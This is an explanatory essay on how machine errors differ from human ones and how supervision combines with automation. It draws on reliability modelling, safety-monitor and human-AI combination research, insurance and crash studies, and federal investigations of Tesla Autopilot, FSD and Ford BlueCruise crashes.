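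People also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, and their score of 0.331 with each other in the 2020 picture experiment is well above chance. Xu and colleagues found that mild distortions often create what they call false leads, which draw several observers to the same wrong answer, and some of these misled the models as well. In the baggage-search experiment described earlier, people in general were more likely to miss a target when targets were rare. One driver after another can miss the same hidden stop sign, and people who learned to drive in the same way may share a bad habit. Human drivers' errors are therefore not independent, and anyone who assumes they are will exaggerate how unusual machines are. But people differ in eyesight, experience and alertness, while copies of a program differ only in what their sensors pick up.

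### Do better models err more like people?

As AI models improve, the kinds of errors they make change, as well as the number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models tests adapted from ones psychologists use with patients. On a memory task, weaker models more often misread the material or the instructions, while stronger models read them correctly but lost track of what they had already done. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) followed image-description software over a decade and found that older systems more often misidentified objects, such as mistaking a doorway for a mirror, or left out important objects they had recognised. Newer systems still make such mistakes. For example, a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun.

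These changes do not show that AI errors are steadily becoming more like human ones. The silhouette results suggest this for a few of the best vision models, but for language models there is more evidence that they are becoming like each other. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to judge how hard exam questions would be for students, and found that larger models converged on a shared view that differed from the students' actual experience. Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models err alike fits this, but it also has a less worrying explanation. The questions that two accurate models both get wrong are the trickiest ones, which are more likely to have a tempting wrong option, so their errors could look more alike even if the models had not converged.

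### One correction for every copy

A driver who learns from a near miss improves only her own driving. A carmaker that finds a fault in its driving software can correct it in every car with one update and build new cars with the correction included. This is probably the strongest reason to expect machines to keep getting safer, although the same update can also introduce a new fault in every car at once.

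Correcting a learned system is harder than correcting ordinary code, because its behaviour comes from training and a change meant to fix one weakness can create another. Geirhos and colleagues found an example of this in their 2021 tests. Some of the models had been through adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image's pixels. The more of this training a model had, the worse it performed on images with ordinary damage. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

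Simpler remedies can fail as well. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, telling models not to miss anything made no measurable difference to their lists of items on a screen. In a test on 20 screens, GPT-6.1's default reasoning setting added about 19 errors per screen, most of them reports of things that weren't there. More training on the specific problem sometimes works better. Schneier and Sanders note that LLMs tend to overlook facts in the middle of long documents, and that extra training in finding them seems to help.

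Whether a remedy works depends partly on the type of error. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question. The erratic part of the error fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the systematic part did not change. Averaging suits questions that one can ask again, but not actions that can't be repeated, such as driving a car through a junction.

### The human causes that disappear

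Software can't be drunk, asleep or distracted by a phone, so driverless operation removes these causes of error from the automated car, although a drunk driver in another car can still hit it. The causes remain in supervised automation. A Level 2 driver can be drunk or drowsy while she supervises, and watching a machine that rarely needs intervention may make her drowsier than driving would. The same is true of the on-call human in the driver's seat. People who write the software, maintain the sensors or answer calls at a remote desk can also be tired or distracted, but their mistakes affect the car differently from a driver's.

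Eliminating one cause of a type of crash doesn't prevent all crashes of that type. A car can drift out of its lane because the driver is sleepy or because its software misreads the lane markings. We therefore have to count all lane departures, whatever their cause, to know whether automation has made them rarer.

Removing a person from a task removes useful abilities along with human weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) emphasises that people monitor their own work and can recover when errors start to build up, even if a machine is better at each separate step. It discusses a chess endgame in which Claude Code, an AI programming agent, had feedback and tools but appeared to lack this ability. One example can't show how general the weakness is, but it suggests checking whether an automated system can respond to signs of trouble before identifying the cause, as a sober and attentive driver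 can by slowing down.

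## How do machine errors and human checks combine?

A machine's error does harm only if nobody corrects it in time. The harm per use of a supervised machine is therefore its error rate multiplied by the miss rate of the person watching it.

Suppose a car makes 10 dangerous errors in every 10,000 trips and its driver misses 10% of them, so that one trip in 10,000 ends in harm. The maker then improves the software until the car makes only 2 errors per 10,000 trips. Now that errors are rarer, the driver misses 90% of them. Harmful trips rise to 1.8 per 10,000, even though the car makes one-fifth as many errors. If the maker then removes the driver, the rate rises again, but only to 2.

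Most of the increase in accidents came while the driver was still in her seat. She had once caught nine errors in ten, but an analyst who compared accidents just before and just after her removal would find a rise of only 11% and might conclude that she had never been much use.

These miss rates are invented, and the second is probably too high. Harm rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example the miss rate grew ninefold, but miss rates differed by much less in the baggage-search and flight-simulator experiments described earlier. Those experiments didn't follow anyone through months of daily use, so a larger rise remains possible.

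The harm from a less attentive driver is also limited, because at worst the driver misses every error. Once the car makes fewer than 1 error in 10,000 trips, it is safer than the original car and driver together, even if the driver catches nothing. If the driver used to catch 90% of errors, the software has to become ten times better before this is guaranteed.

### Fog and ladders

People miss some errors far more often than others, which an average miss rate doesn't show. Ana might supervise either of two cars, each of which meets a million traffic situations. Both cars err once in 10,000 times (a rate of 0.0001) in 90% of situations and once in 100 times (0.01) in the other 10%, so each has an average error rate of 0.00109.

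The fog car makes most of its errors in fog, where Ana can't see well either. She misses 60% of its errors there and 5% of its errors elsewhere. The ladder car makes most of its errors with odd objects on the road, which she recognises at a glance. She misses only 5% of those errors, but 60% of its rarer errors elsewhere. These numbers are invented too.

| Per million situations | Fog car | Ladder car |
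|---|---|---|
| Errors where the car is strong | 90 | 90 |
| Errors where the car is weak | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors Ana misses where the car is strong | 4.5 | 54 |
| Errors Ana misses where the car is weak | 600 | 50 |
| Harm with Ana watching | about 605 | 104 |
| Harm without her | 1,090 | 1,090 |

With Ana, harm per situation is about 0.00060 in the fog car and 0.00010 in the ladder car. Removing her multiplies it by about 1.8 in the fog car and 10.5 in the ladder car, although the two cars' software is equally good on average.

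Ana misses 55% of the real errors in the fog car and under 10% in the ladder car, but a badly designed test would give the opposite impression. If the maker planted artificial errors evenly across all situations, she would miss about 10% of them in the fog car and 55% in the ladder car. The results differ because real errors are not spread evenly.

An attentive supervisor is more valuable when the machine's errors are unlike our own. In the ladder car, Ana does well in the situations the machine handles badly, so she catches most of its errors. Looking away also adds more harm there than in the fog car. If she watches the road only half the time and catches nothing while she isn't looking, harm rises by 40% in the fog car, to about 847, and almost sixfold in the ladder car, to 597.

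Unfortunately, if Ana watches only when the driving looks difficult to her, she will look up in fog but not on the clear, straight road where she would spot a ladder immediately. The picture and exam studies of AI errors can't show which effect is stronger, because none of them put a person in charge of a moving machine.

### Why separate programs fail together

Reliability engineers worked out the mathematics of overlapping failures in the 1980s while studying redundant software. To protect a nuclear plant against software faults, a company can have two teams separately write versions of the same safety program, and let either version shut down the reactor. If each version fails on one demand in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* why engineers should not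 assume independence, even if the teams never speak to each other.

Their explanation starts with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Some demands are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on demand x. Two separately written programs both fail on that demand with probability θ(x)². Over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs, this gives

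P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands, and it can only add to that probability. In the review's small worked example, a single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.0034% of demands, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing on the same demand.

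The model treats both teams as drawing on the same methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that work in deliberately different ways, with different programming languages or tests, for example. What is hard for team A may then be easy for team B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (average of A's failure rate × average of B's) + covariance of the two rates

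The covariance is positive if the programs tend to fail on the same demands and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. When it is negative, the pair fails less often than it would if the programs failed independently.

A car and its supervisor can form such a pair. Multiplying the averages gives 0.00011 for the fog car and 0.00059 for the ladder car. The covariance adds 0.00049 to the fog car's figure and subtracts 0.00049 from the ladder car's.

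A second check can improve reliability even when its failures overlap with those of the first. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, yet groups of three that decided by majority vote were, on average, ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were still considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average doesn't show how reliable any particular group is. Companies can't work this out from the models either, because estimating θ for a real product would take many separately written programs, and companies seldom have more than two or three. To find out how well a particular pair works, a company has to test that pair.

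### A thousand cars on one bad day

A fleet whose cars all run the same program has no diversity of design. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 such cars, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day, so that one car fails per day on average. If the cars fail independently, ten or more will fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they always fail together, all 1,000 will fail about once in 1,000 days and none will fail on the other days, though harm per use is the same as when they fail independently.

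*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) compares two ways a pair of emergency cooling pumps can fail when only one needs to start. If each pump independently fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. But if conditions one time in ten make every pump fail, and every pump works the rest of the time, the second pump adds no protection.

Real equipment usually falls between these extremes because some conditions strain it more than others. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars has a 0.05% chance of failing on most days, but about a 5% chance on the one day in a hundred that is foggy. The average is still about 1 in 1,000. The fleet has a failure about every other day in ordinary weather and about 50 on the foggy day. If each car has its own driver, 50 drivers can respond to 50 failures at once, but a few remote operators can't.

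It isn't clear whether such joint failures become relatively more common as machines improve, and Littlewood found little hard evidence on the question. In the hardware data that Littlewood cites, when one unit fails there is a 7% to 40% chance that the same cause has disabled its backups. That percentage will rise if engineers make each unit more reliable without finding the faults that all the units share, although they often treat it as fixed.

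### Improving the machine in the wrong place

When people miss some machine errors far more often than others, removing many of the errors they usually catch can prevent very little harm. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents an example from breast cancer screening. A program marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The numbers are illustrative, though the researchers considered their size realistic.

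Of every 1,000 patients with cancer, 900 have cancers that are easy to detect and 100 have difficult ones. The program fails to mark 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones, or 104 in all. Readers miss 18% of the easy cancers that the program failed to mark and 14% of those it marked, so the marks make little difference. The marks matter much more for difficult cancers, which readers miss 90% of the time without a mark and 40% with one. Together, the reader and the program miss 189 of the 1,000 cancers.

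Making the program ten times better on easy cancers would eliminate 57 of its 104 failures but prevent only about 2 missed diagnoses. The same improvement on difficult cancers would eliminate just 37 failures but prevent about 18 missed diagnoses. Even a perfect program would leave 166 missed cancers, because readers would still dismiss some that it had marked.

In real data, a gap like the one between 90% and 40% would not prove that the marks help, because the difficult group might contain some cancers that both the program and the readers find and others that both miss. Strigini and colleagues point out that only dividing the cases more finely could show whether the marks help.

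That calculation keeps the reader's miss rates fixed, but the errors a better machine still makes may be harder to catch. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this with a car in a simulated city. A neural network drove the car, while a separate program, the safety monitor, used laser measurements to look for obstacles and braked if it predicted a crash. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 test drives, recording every crash. They then replayed the drives with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds.

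The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network, in a city with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes the monitor failed to prevent | 25% | 40% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Compared with the less well-trained network, the better-trained one crashed 26% less by itself but 18% more with the monitor attached. Averaged over four levels of traffic, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed the monitor would work as well as before would have predicted 0.107.

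The monitor was a program that couldn't become complacent, and it didn't change. Its miss rate rose only because the network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent. So if drivers miss a larger share of errors after a car improves, that alone doesn't prove they have become complacent, because the remaining errors may be harder to catch.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that this can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. The simulated car was far too unsafe to resemble a real product. More training still helped overall, since the fifth version crashed less than the first at every level of traffic, with or without the monitor.

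### When people overrule a correct machine

Supervisors sometimes overrule a machine that was right, as when a driver swerves to avoid a shadow and hits another car. The simple formula leaves out this possibility, so we have to add the harm supervisors cause when the machine has made no error.

A supervisor's mistaken interventions matter more as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct actions to disrupt. If a car makes 2 errors per 10,000 trips and its driver misses 90% of them, she prevents one harm in every 50,000 trips. If she also turns more than one safe trip in 50,000 into a harmful one, the car would be safer without her.

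Most studies of human help for AI concern decisions made on a screen. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Human and AI together, against people alone | +0.64 |
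| Human and AI together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone. The loss came from tasks at which the AI was better than people. In one experiment, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so adding people raised the error rate from 27% to 31%. When the same researchers tested bird pictures, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Their data are consistent with this, but they did not test it directly.

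The usual remedies, explaining the AI's answer and showing its confidence, made no statistically significant difference. Only three experiments divided the task between the AI and people in advance. They showed a small average gain (0.22), but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely across the 106 experiments, and the team could explain only some of the variation.

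The meta-analysis is partly out of date, because its experiments ended in mid-2023 and AI has improved a great deal since. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, adding a person may lower performance at more of them, but this extrapolates from older systems. There is less evidence from ordinary workplaces. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025), a later review of clinical AI, found comparatively few studies that followed human and machine decisions forward in time in real clinical settings.

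The experiments also differ from driving because, in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. A supervised car acts without waiting for its driver, who must notice a problem before she can overrule the car. She therefore has fewer chances to spoil a correct action than someone who must approve every answer, but she can miss errors by looking away.

### Severity, speed and people who adapt

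The formula counts a scraped bumper and a death as one harm each. In the opening example, harm rose from 1 to 1.8 per 10,000 trips, but people would still be safer if the improved software had eliminated the errors at high speed and left only those in car parks. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers one way to correct for this. It scores each threat by its seriousness, then compares the monitored machine with the same machine unmonitored. A negative score means the monitor has made the machine less safe.

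Speed is also left out, although it partly determines the miss rate. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 95 feet every second. If a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake, she will miss every error that leaves her only two seconds. The same driver might catch nearly every error in a car park, where she has longer to react and the car can stop almost at once. A miss rate measured in slow traffic is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate on motorways, even for the same person in the same car.

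People also adapt to the machine, so the error rate and the miss rate can't be set separately. Strigini and colleagues note that as readers of X-rays get used to a program, they may become complacent or better at detecting its failures. They may also not adapt at all. Fewer than 1% of screened patients have cancer and the program seldom fails to mark one, so a reader may see too few failures to notice that the program has improved. A driver gets more feedback because she is in the car for every mile, and she may relax after a few weeks without a problem.

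This adaptation is hard to measure because trials change the conditions that produce it. To finish in a reasonable time, researchers include far more cancers than a clinic would see. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so readers may do better in the trial than at work.

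## What happens to crashes when a driver supervises the car?

Crashes on public roads reflect years of people driving their own cars rather than the artificial conditions of a trial, but it is hard to work out what the automation contributed. Cars that can steer themselves usually also have automatic emergency braking, most owners use the automated steering only occasionally, and people who pay extra for it may drive differently from people who don't. The studies that best account for these complications find a clear benefit from emergency braking but no convincing benefit from supervised automation.

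### Braking in an emergency or steering all the time

Crash avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane departure prevention (which steers a car back when it starts to leave its lane), act only when there is danger, while a Level 2 system works the whole time it is on.

In theory, continuous control could prevent more crashes. IIHS (2024) notes that adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances and fewer lane changes, and that lane centering might keep a car from drifting. But supervised automation can lower the total number of crashes only by preventing those that the emergency features would have missed. It relies on similar sensors, so it may fail to prevent many of the same crashes.

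In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, searched insurance claims for an extra benefit by comparing cars of the same makes with different equipment. The table shows the change in claims for damage to other people's property, relative to cars with none of these features.

| Equipment | Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | BMW and Mini, 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | −8% | −13% |
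| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | No further gain | −25% |
| The same, plus lane centering (Level 2) | No further gain | No further gain |

Even the 25% may not be due to cruise control at all. Jessica Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking. Their braking system used a camera as well as radar and worked at all speeds, while the radar-only version on some models worked only up to 35 miles an hour.

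Insurance claims are also a rough measure of how partial automation affects crashes. They don't show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on. A large share of them come from low-speed scrapes, which could hide a real benefit on highways.

### Why did the Nissans also crash less on slow roads?

Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, looked for that hidden benefit in police-reported crashes of the same Nissans and BMWs in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She included only the types of crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent. She separated crashes on limited-access highways, where drivers mostly use these systems, from those on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. She calculated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and gender.

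On highways, Nissan Rogues with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often per mile than Rogues without it. The reduction was 54% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control and 62% for cars with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system. The ProPILOT cars had 26% fewer of these crashes per mile than cars with emergency braking alone, with a 95% confidence interval from no difference to 45% fewer.

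Cicchino ran the same comparison on slow roads. Below 37 miles an hour, ProPILOT's lane centering works only behind another vehicle, and drivers seldom use such systems on local streets. If the system was preventing the crashes, the ProPILOT cars' advantage should have been smaller on these roads. But they had 43% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with emergency braking alone. Some drivers may have used the cruise control in town, but probably not enough to produce a reduction at least as large as the one on highways. Something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible.

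Low use of these systems also suggests that ProPILOT doesn't explain the whole drop in crashes. In one field test, Volvo drivers had their Level 2 system on for only 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average, depending on the version. Owners of 28% of the cars with GM's Super Cruise never used it. Nobody knows how much the Rogue owners used ProPILOT. But if they used it for 20% of highway miles, and crashes were spread evenly over those miles, preventing every rear-end crash while it was on would have cut the total by only 20%, less than the 26% Cicchino found.

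Better headlights may partly explain why Rogues with ProPILOT had fewer crashes in which the car left its lane. On highways, they had 25% fewer of these crashes than Rogues with only lane departure prevention, and 34% fewer than Rogues with neither system (IIHS's press release gives 44% for the second comparison). The difference was concentrated in the dark, where it reached 43%. IIHS rated the standard headlights on Rogues of that age poor, and ProPILOT cars were more likely to have the better headlights that came with an optional package.

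Other IIHS research found that such headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so they can't account for all of the 43%. Chance may have played a part, since the ProPILOT cars had only 21 lane departure crashes on highways in the dark. Differences in where and how their owners drive may also have contributed.

BMWs with the Level 2 system had 11% fewer lane departure crashes than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino did not compare their rear-end crashes because she could not separate the effect of the Level 2 system from that of the better emergency braking.

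These findings don't show that supervised automation is useless. Cicchino could not tell whether the automation was on during any of the crashes, and she could not separate the miles driven by road type. The cars were five to eleven years old when she published, and newer systems may do better. She cites one study of Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk on highways, and another in which drivers braked hard less often with the system on than when driving by hand in similar conditions. The second result is mildly encouraging, though hard braking is only a rough indicator of crash risk.

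Even a very good system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. According to Cicchino, rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021. If drivers used a perfect system for half of their interstate miles, it would prevent about 3% of all crashes, including some that emergency braking would have prevented anyway. The effect on deaths could be larger, because highway crashes happen at high speed.

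### Newer cars with more emergency features

Evidence for crash avoidance features has kept growing. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports HLDI's study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with front emergency braking alone had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars with the fullest bundle, which added features such as pedestrian detection, lane departure prevention and emergency braking in reverse, had 39% fewer. Claims for injuries to other people were 9% lower with front emergency braking alone and 21% lower with the fullest bundle, but the 21% difference was not statistically significant.

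The extra features explain only part of the difference between 13% and 39%, because the fuller bundles came on newer cars, which also had better versions of the older features. Much of the gain came from automatic braking in reverse, which prevents bumps in car parks. Adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers brought no further benefit, perhaps because it starts working only after about 20 minutes at speeds above 41 miles an hour.

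The average claim also became more expensive with most of the bundles. Sensors make repairs more expensive, and the features mainly prevent slow crashes, which removes cheap claims from the average. The average cost per claim can therefore rise even when the features improve safety.

The fullest Mazda bundle included adaptive cruise control but not lane centering, so the study doesn't measure Level 2 driving. No independent study appears to have repeated Cicchino's comparison for the newest supervised systems yet. Evidence about those systems comes mostly from investigations of individual crashes, which show how supervision fails but not how often.

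### 467 crashes with Autopilot

NHTSA's largest such investigation concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with a steering feature called Autosteer. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency examined 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, many because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or there was too little data to judge. The remaining 467 fell into three groups, which NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down further.

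| Kind of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled the steering, apparently by accident, and the car left its lane | 111 | 0 |

Frontal collisions made up 45% of the crashes and all of the fatal ones. They tend to be severe because neither the car nor the driver slows down. In Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. In North Carolina in March 2023, another Tesla hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the danger in time to avoid the first crash and to avoid the second or make it less severe.

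For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. It would have been visible for less than two seconds in only eight. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's actions in 135 crashes. About 82% of these drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered less than a second before impact or not at all.

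An earlier stage of the investigation looked at 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA found that Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average, so a driver who waited for the car to hand over control would have had too little time to react.

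Fortune (2022), citing the agency's findings, reported that many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but still did nothing. Autopilot checked whether drivers were holding the wheel, but a person can do that while thinking about something else.

The 82% comes only from crashes, so it doesn't measure the miss rate of Autopilot drivers. NHTSA was looking for crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided, and when a driver brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate. Estimating the miss rate would require counting every dangerous error Autopilot made, including those that drivers corrected. The agency's figures show that many drivers in these crashes had time to react and did not, but they are weak evidence of how common such crashes are.

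### When nobody is steering

The 111 accidental cancellations were possible only because a person and a machine shared the driving. If a Tesla driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In the investigation's most detailed data, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within five seconds.

Autopilot's design made this mistake easier. The system resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and shut Autosteer off if she persisted. Other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, then resumed lane centering by themselves. The agency called Tesla an outlier that combined weak checks on the driver with a system that let her do very little. It also objected that the name Autopilot suggests the driver is not in control.

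Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings and reduce confusion about which features were on. It conceded that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another to check whether the fix worked.

Tesla owners also complained that their cars braked suddenly at speed with nothing ahead. NHTSA closed its investigation, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. Needless braking can cause a crash, but the number of complaints about it doesn't show how many people were injured.

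### The last thirty seconds in San Antonio

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them, reconstructed two fatal crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in detail. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

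On the night of 24 February 2024, a man was driving east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at about 74 miles an hour, in the middle of three lanes. He was using the navigation system to look for a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in his lane. The times in the table come from NTSB records described in Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes*, and the distances are calculated from the car's speed.

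| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3,260 feet | Between here and the impact, the car alerts the driver twice, with a sound and a message |
| 5 seconds | 540 feet | He is looking at the centre screen |
| 3.6 seconds | 390 feet | He looks at the road for a fraction of a second |
| 1.6 seconds | 170 feet | He looks at the road again, just as briefly |
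| 0 seconds | 0 feet | The Ford hits the Honda at about 74 miles an hour |

Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

By a rough calculation, a car at this speed needs about 390 feet to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 0.8 g). He could have stopped with room to spare if he had recognised the Honda when it was five seconds away. At his first glance he could only just have stopped, and by the second he would have hit the Honda before the brakes slowed the car much. Both glances were probably too short for him to understand what he was seeing, so a system that only counted glances at the road would have overestimated how much he had noticed.

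The Honda's visibility is less certain. A driver who swerved around it told investigators that its taillights and hazard lights were off, but evidence showed that at least one taillight was on before the crash, according to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. The NTSB notes that this witness changed lanes in time and then saw the crash in her mirror. This shows that a driver who was watching could avoid the Honda, though not that every driver would have.

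Eight days later, a Mach-E that was speeding on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit stationary vehicles and killed two people. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the board found the driver was drunk, was using a phone and was relying too much on the automation. It is hard to blame the automation alone, since a drunk driver using a phone is dangerous in any car. We can't tell from this one crash whether BlueCruise made her more willing to look away or kept her in her lane for longer than she could have managed herself.

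Skores also reports that Ford's driver monitoring missed long looks away from the road. Ford replied that the board had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Both statements can be true, because a car that depends on an attentive driver can work as designed and still hit a stopped vehicle when the driver isn't watching.

The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that these systems are mainly conveniences and that they don't improve safety, because drivers pay less attention. The pooled studies described earlier support her claim about attention. Two crashes can't show how the systems affect safety on average, so Cicchino's study is much better evidence for her claim that they don't improve it.

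The NTSB recommended better driver monitoring, federal performance standards and a requirement that cars record crash data. Skores notes that no federal rule requires Level 2 systems to keep such data, so manufacturers often can't report crashes properly. Investigators could reconstruct the San Antonio crash only because the Ford had recorded where its driver was looking.

### Errors that leave less time

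Autopilot's frontal crashes mostly involved hazards that an attentive driver could have seen for several seconds. Tesla's more ambitious Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets, where it can make different mistakes. NHTSA excluded 75 crashes involving an early version of FSD from the 467 and has since opened separate investigations of the system.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and hit another vehicle. At least some of these cars had first stopped completely. Other drivers complained that their cars had crossed into oncoming lanes, sometimes with little warning or chance to intervene.

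Even an attentive driver can have trouble when a car stops at a red light and then pulls away. Because the car stopped, she has good reason to think it recognised the light. When it moves, she has to notice, decide that it is wrong and brake before it reaches the crossing traffic. She could see a hazard such as a stopped truck before the car failed to respond to it, but here the hazard begins when the car pulls away. NHTSA is therefore asking whether drivers had enough warning to supervise at all.

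Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Repeated failures by cars with the same software suggest a common cause, although human drivers also run red lights at badly designed junctions. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem at that junction. A correction there doesn't show whether the software would make the same mistake at a similar junction.

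Much of this evidence is still allegation. Of the 58 incidents, 44 came from complaints to the agency, and a driver who has run a red light has a motive to blame the car. The crash reports are stronger evidence that a crash happened, but not necessarily of its cause.

The other investigation concerns poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, leaving FSD to rely on cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can blind. The software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which it apparently failed to do so in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. In several, it had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

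These resemble the errors of the fog car in the earlier example, because the conditions that impair a camera can also make it hard for the driver to see. The missing warning makes matters worse, because a driver who knows that the cameras are impaired may slow down or switch the system off. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the drivers may not have known that the software was performing poorly or that they had to intervene.

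Tesla has developed an update to help the software detect when its cameras can't see. AP (2026) reported Tesla's claim that the update would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says more cautiously that it "may have affected" three. Even by Tesla's account, the other six would still have happened. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

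### Tesla's case for Autopilot

Tesla argues that its cars are safer with Autopilot on, and it publishes crash rates per mile with and without it. Unlike the federal crash counts, these rates account for miles driven. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the company also says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene.

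Drivers sometimes cause crashes that can look like failures of automation. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 went through the front of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the National Transportation Safety Board preliminarily found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The federal count still includes a crash like this if the automation was on shortly beforehand. A careful analyst would not classify it as a software error, although the driver's reason for pressing the pedal might still matter.

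Tesla's published crash rates have several weaknesses, the largest of which involves the type of road. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of all miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A car driven only on interstates would therefore have about 60% fewer crashes per mile than the national average, even without automation. If drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, the published rates make it look safer than it is.

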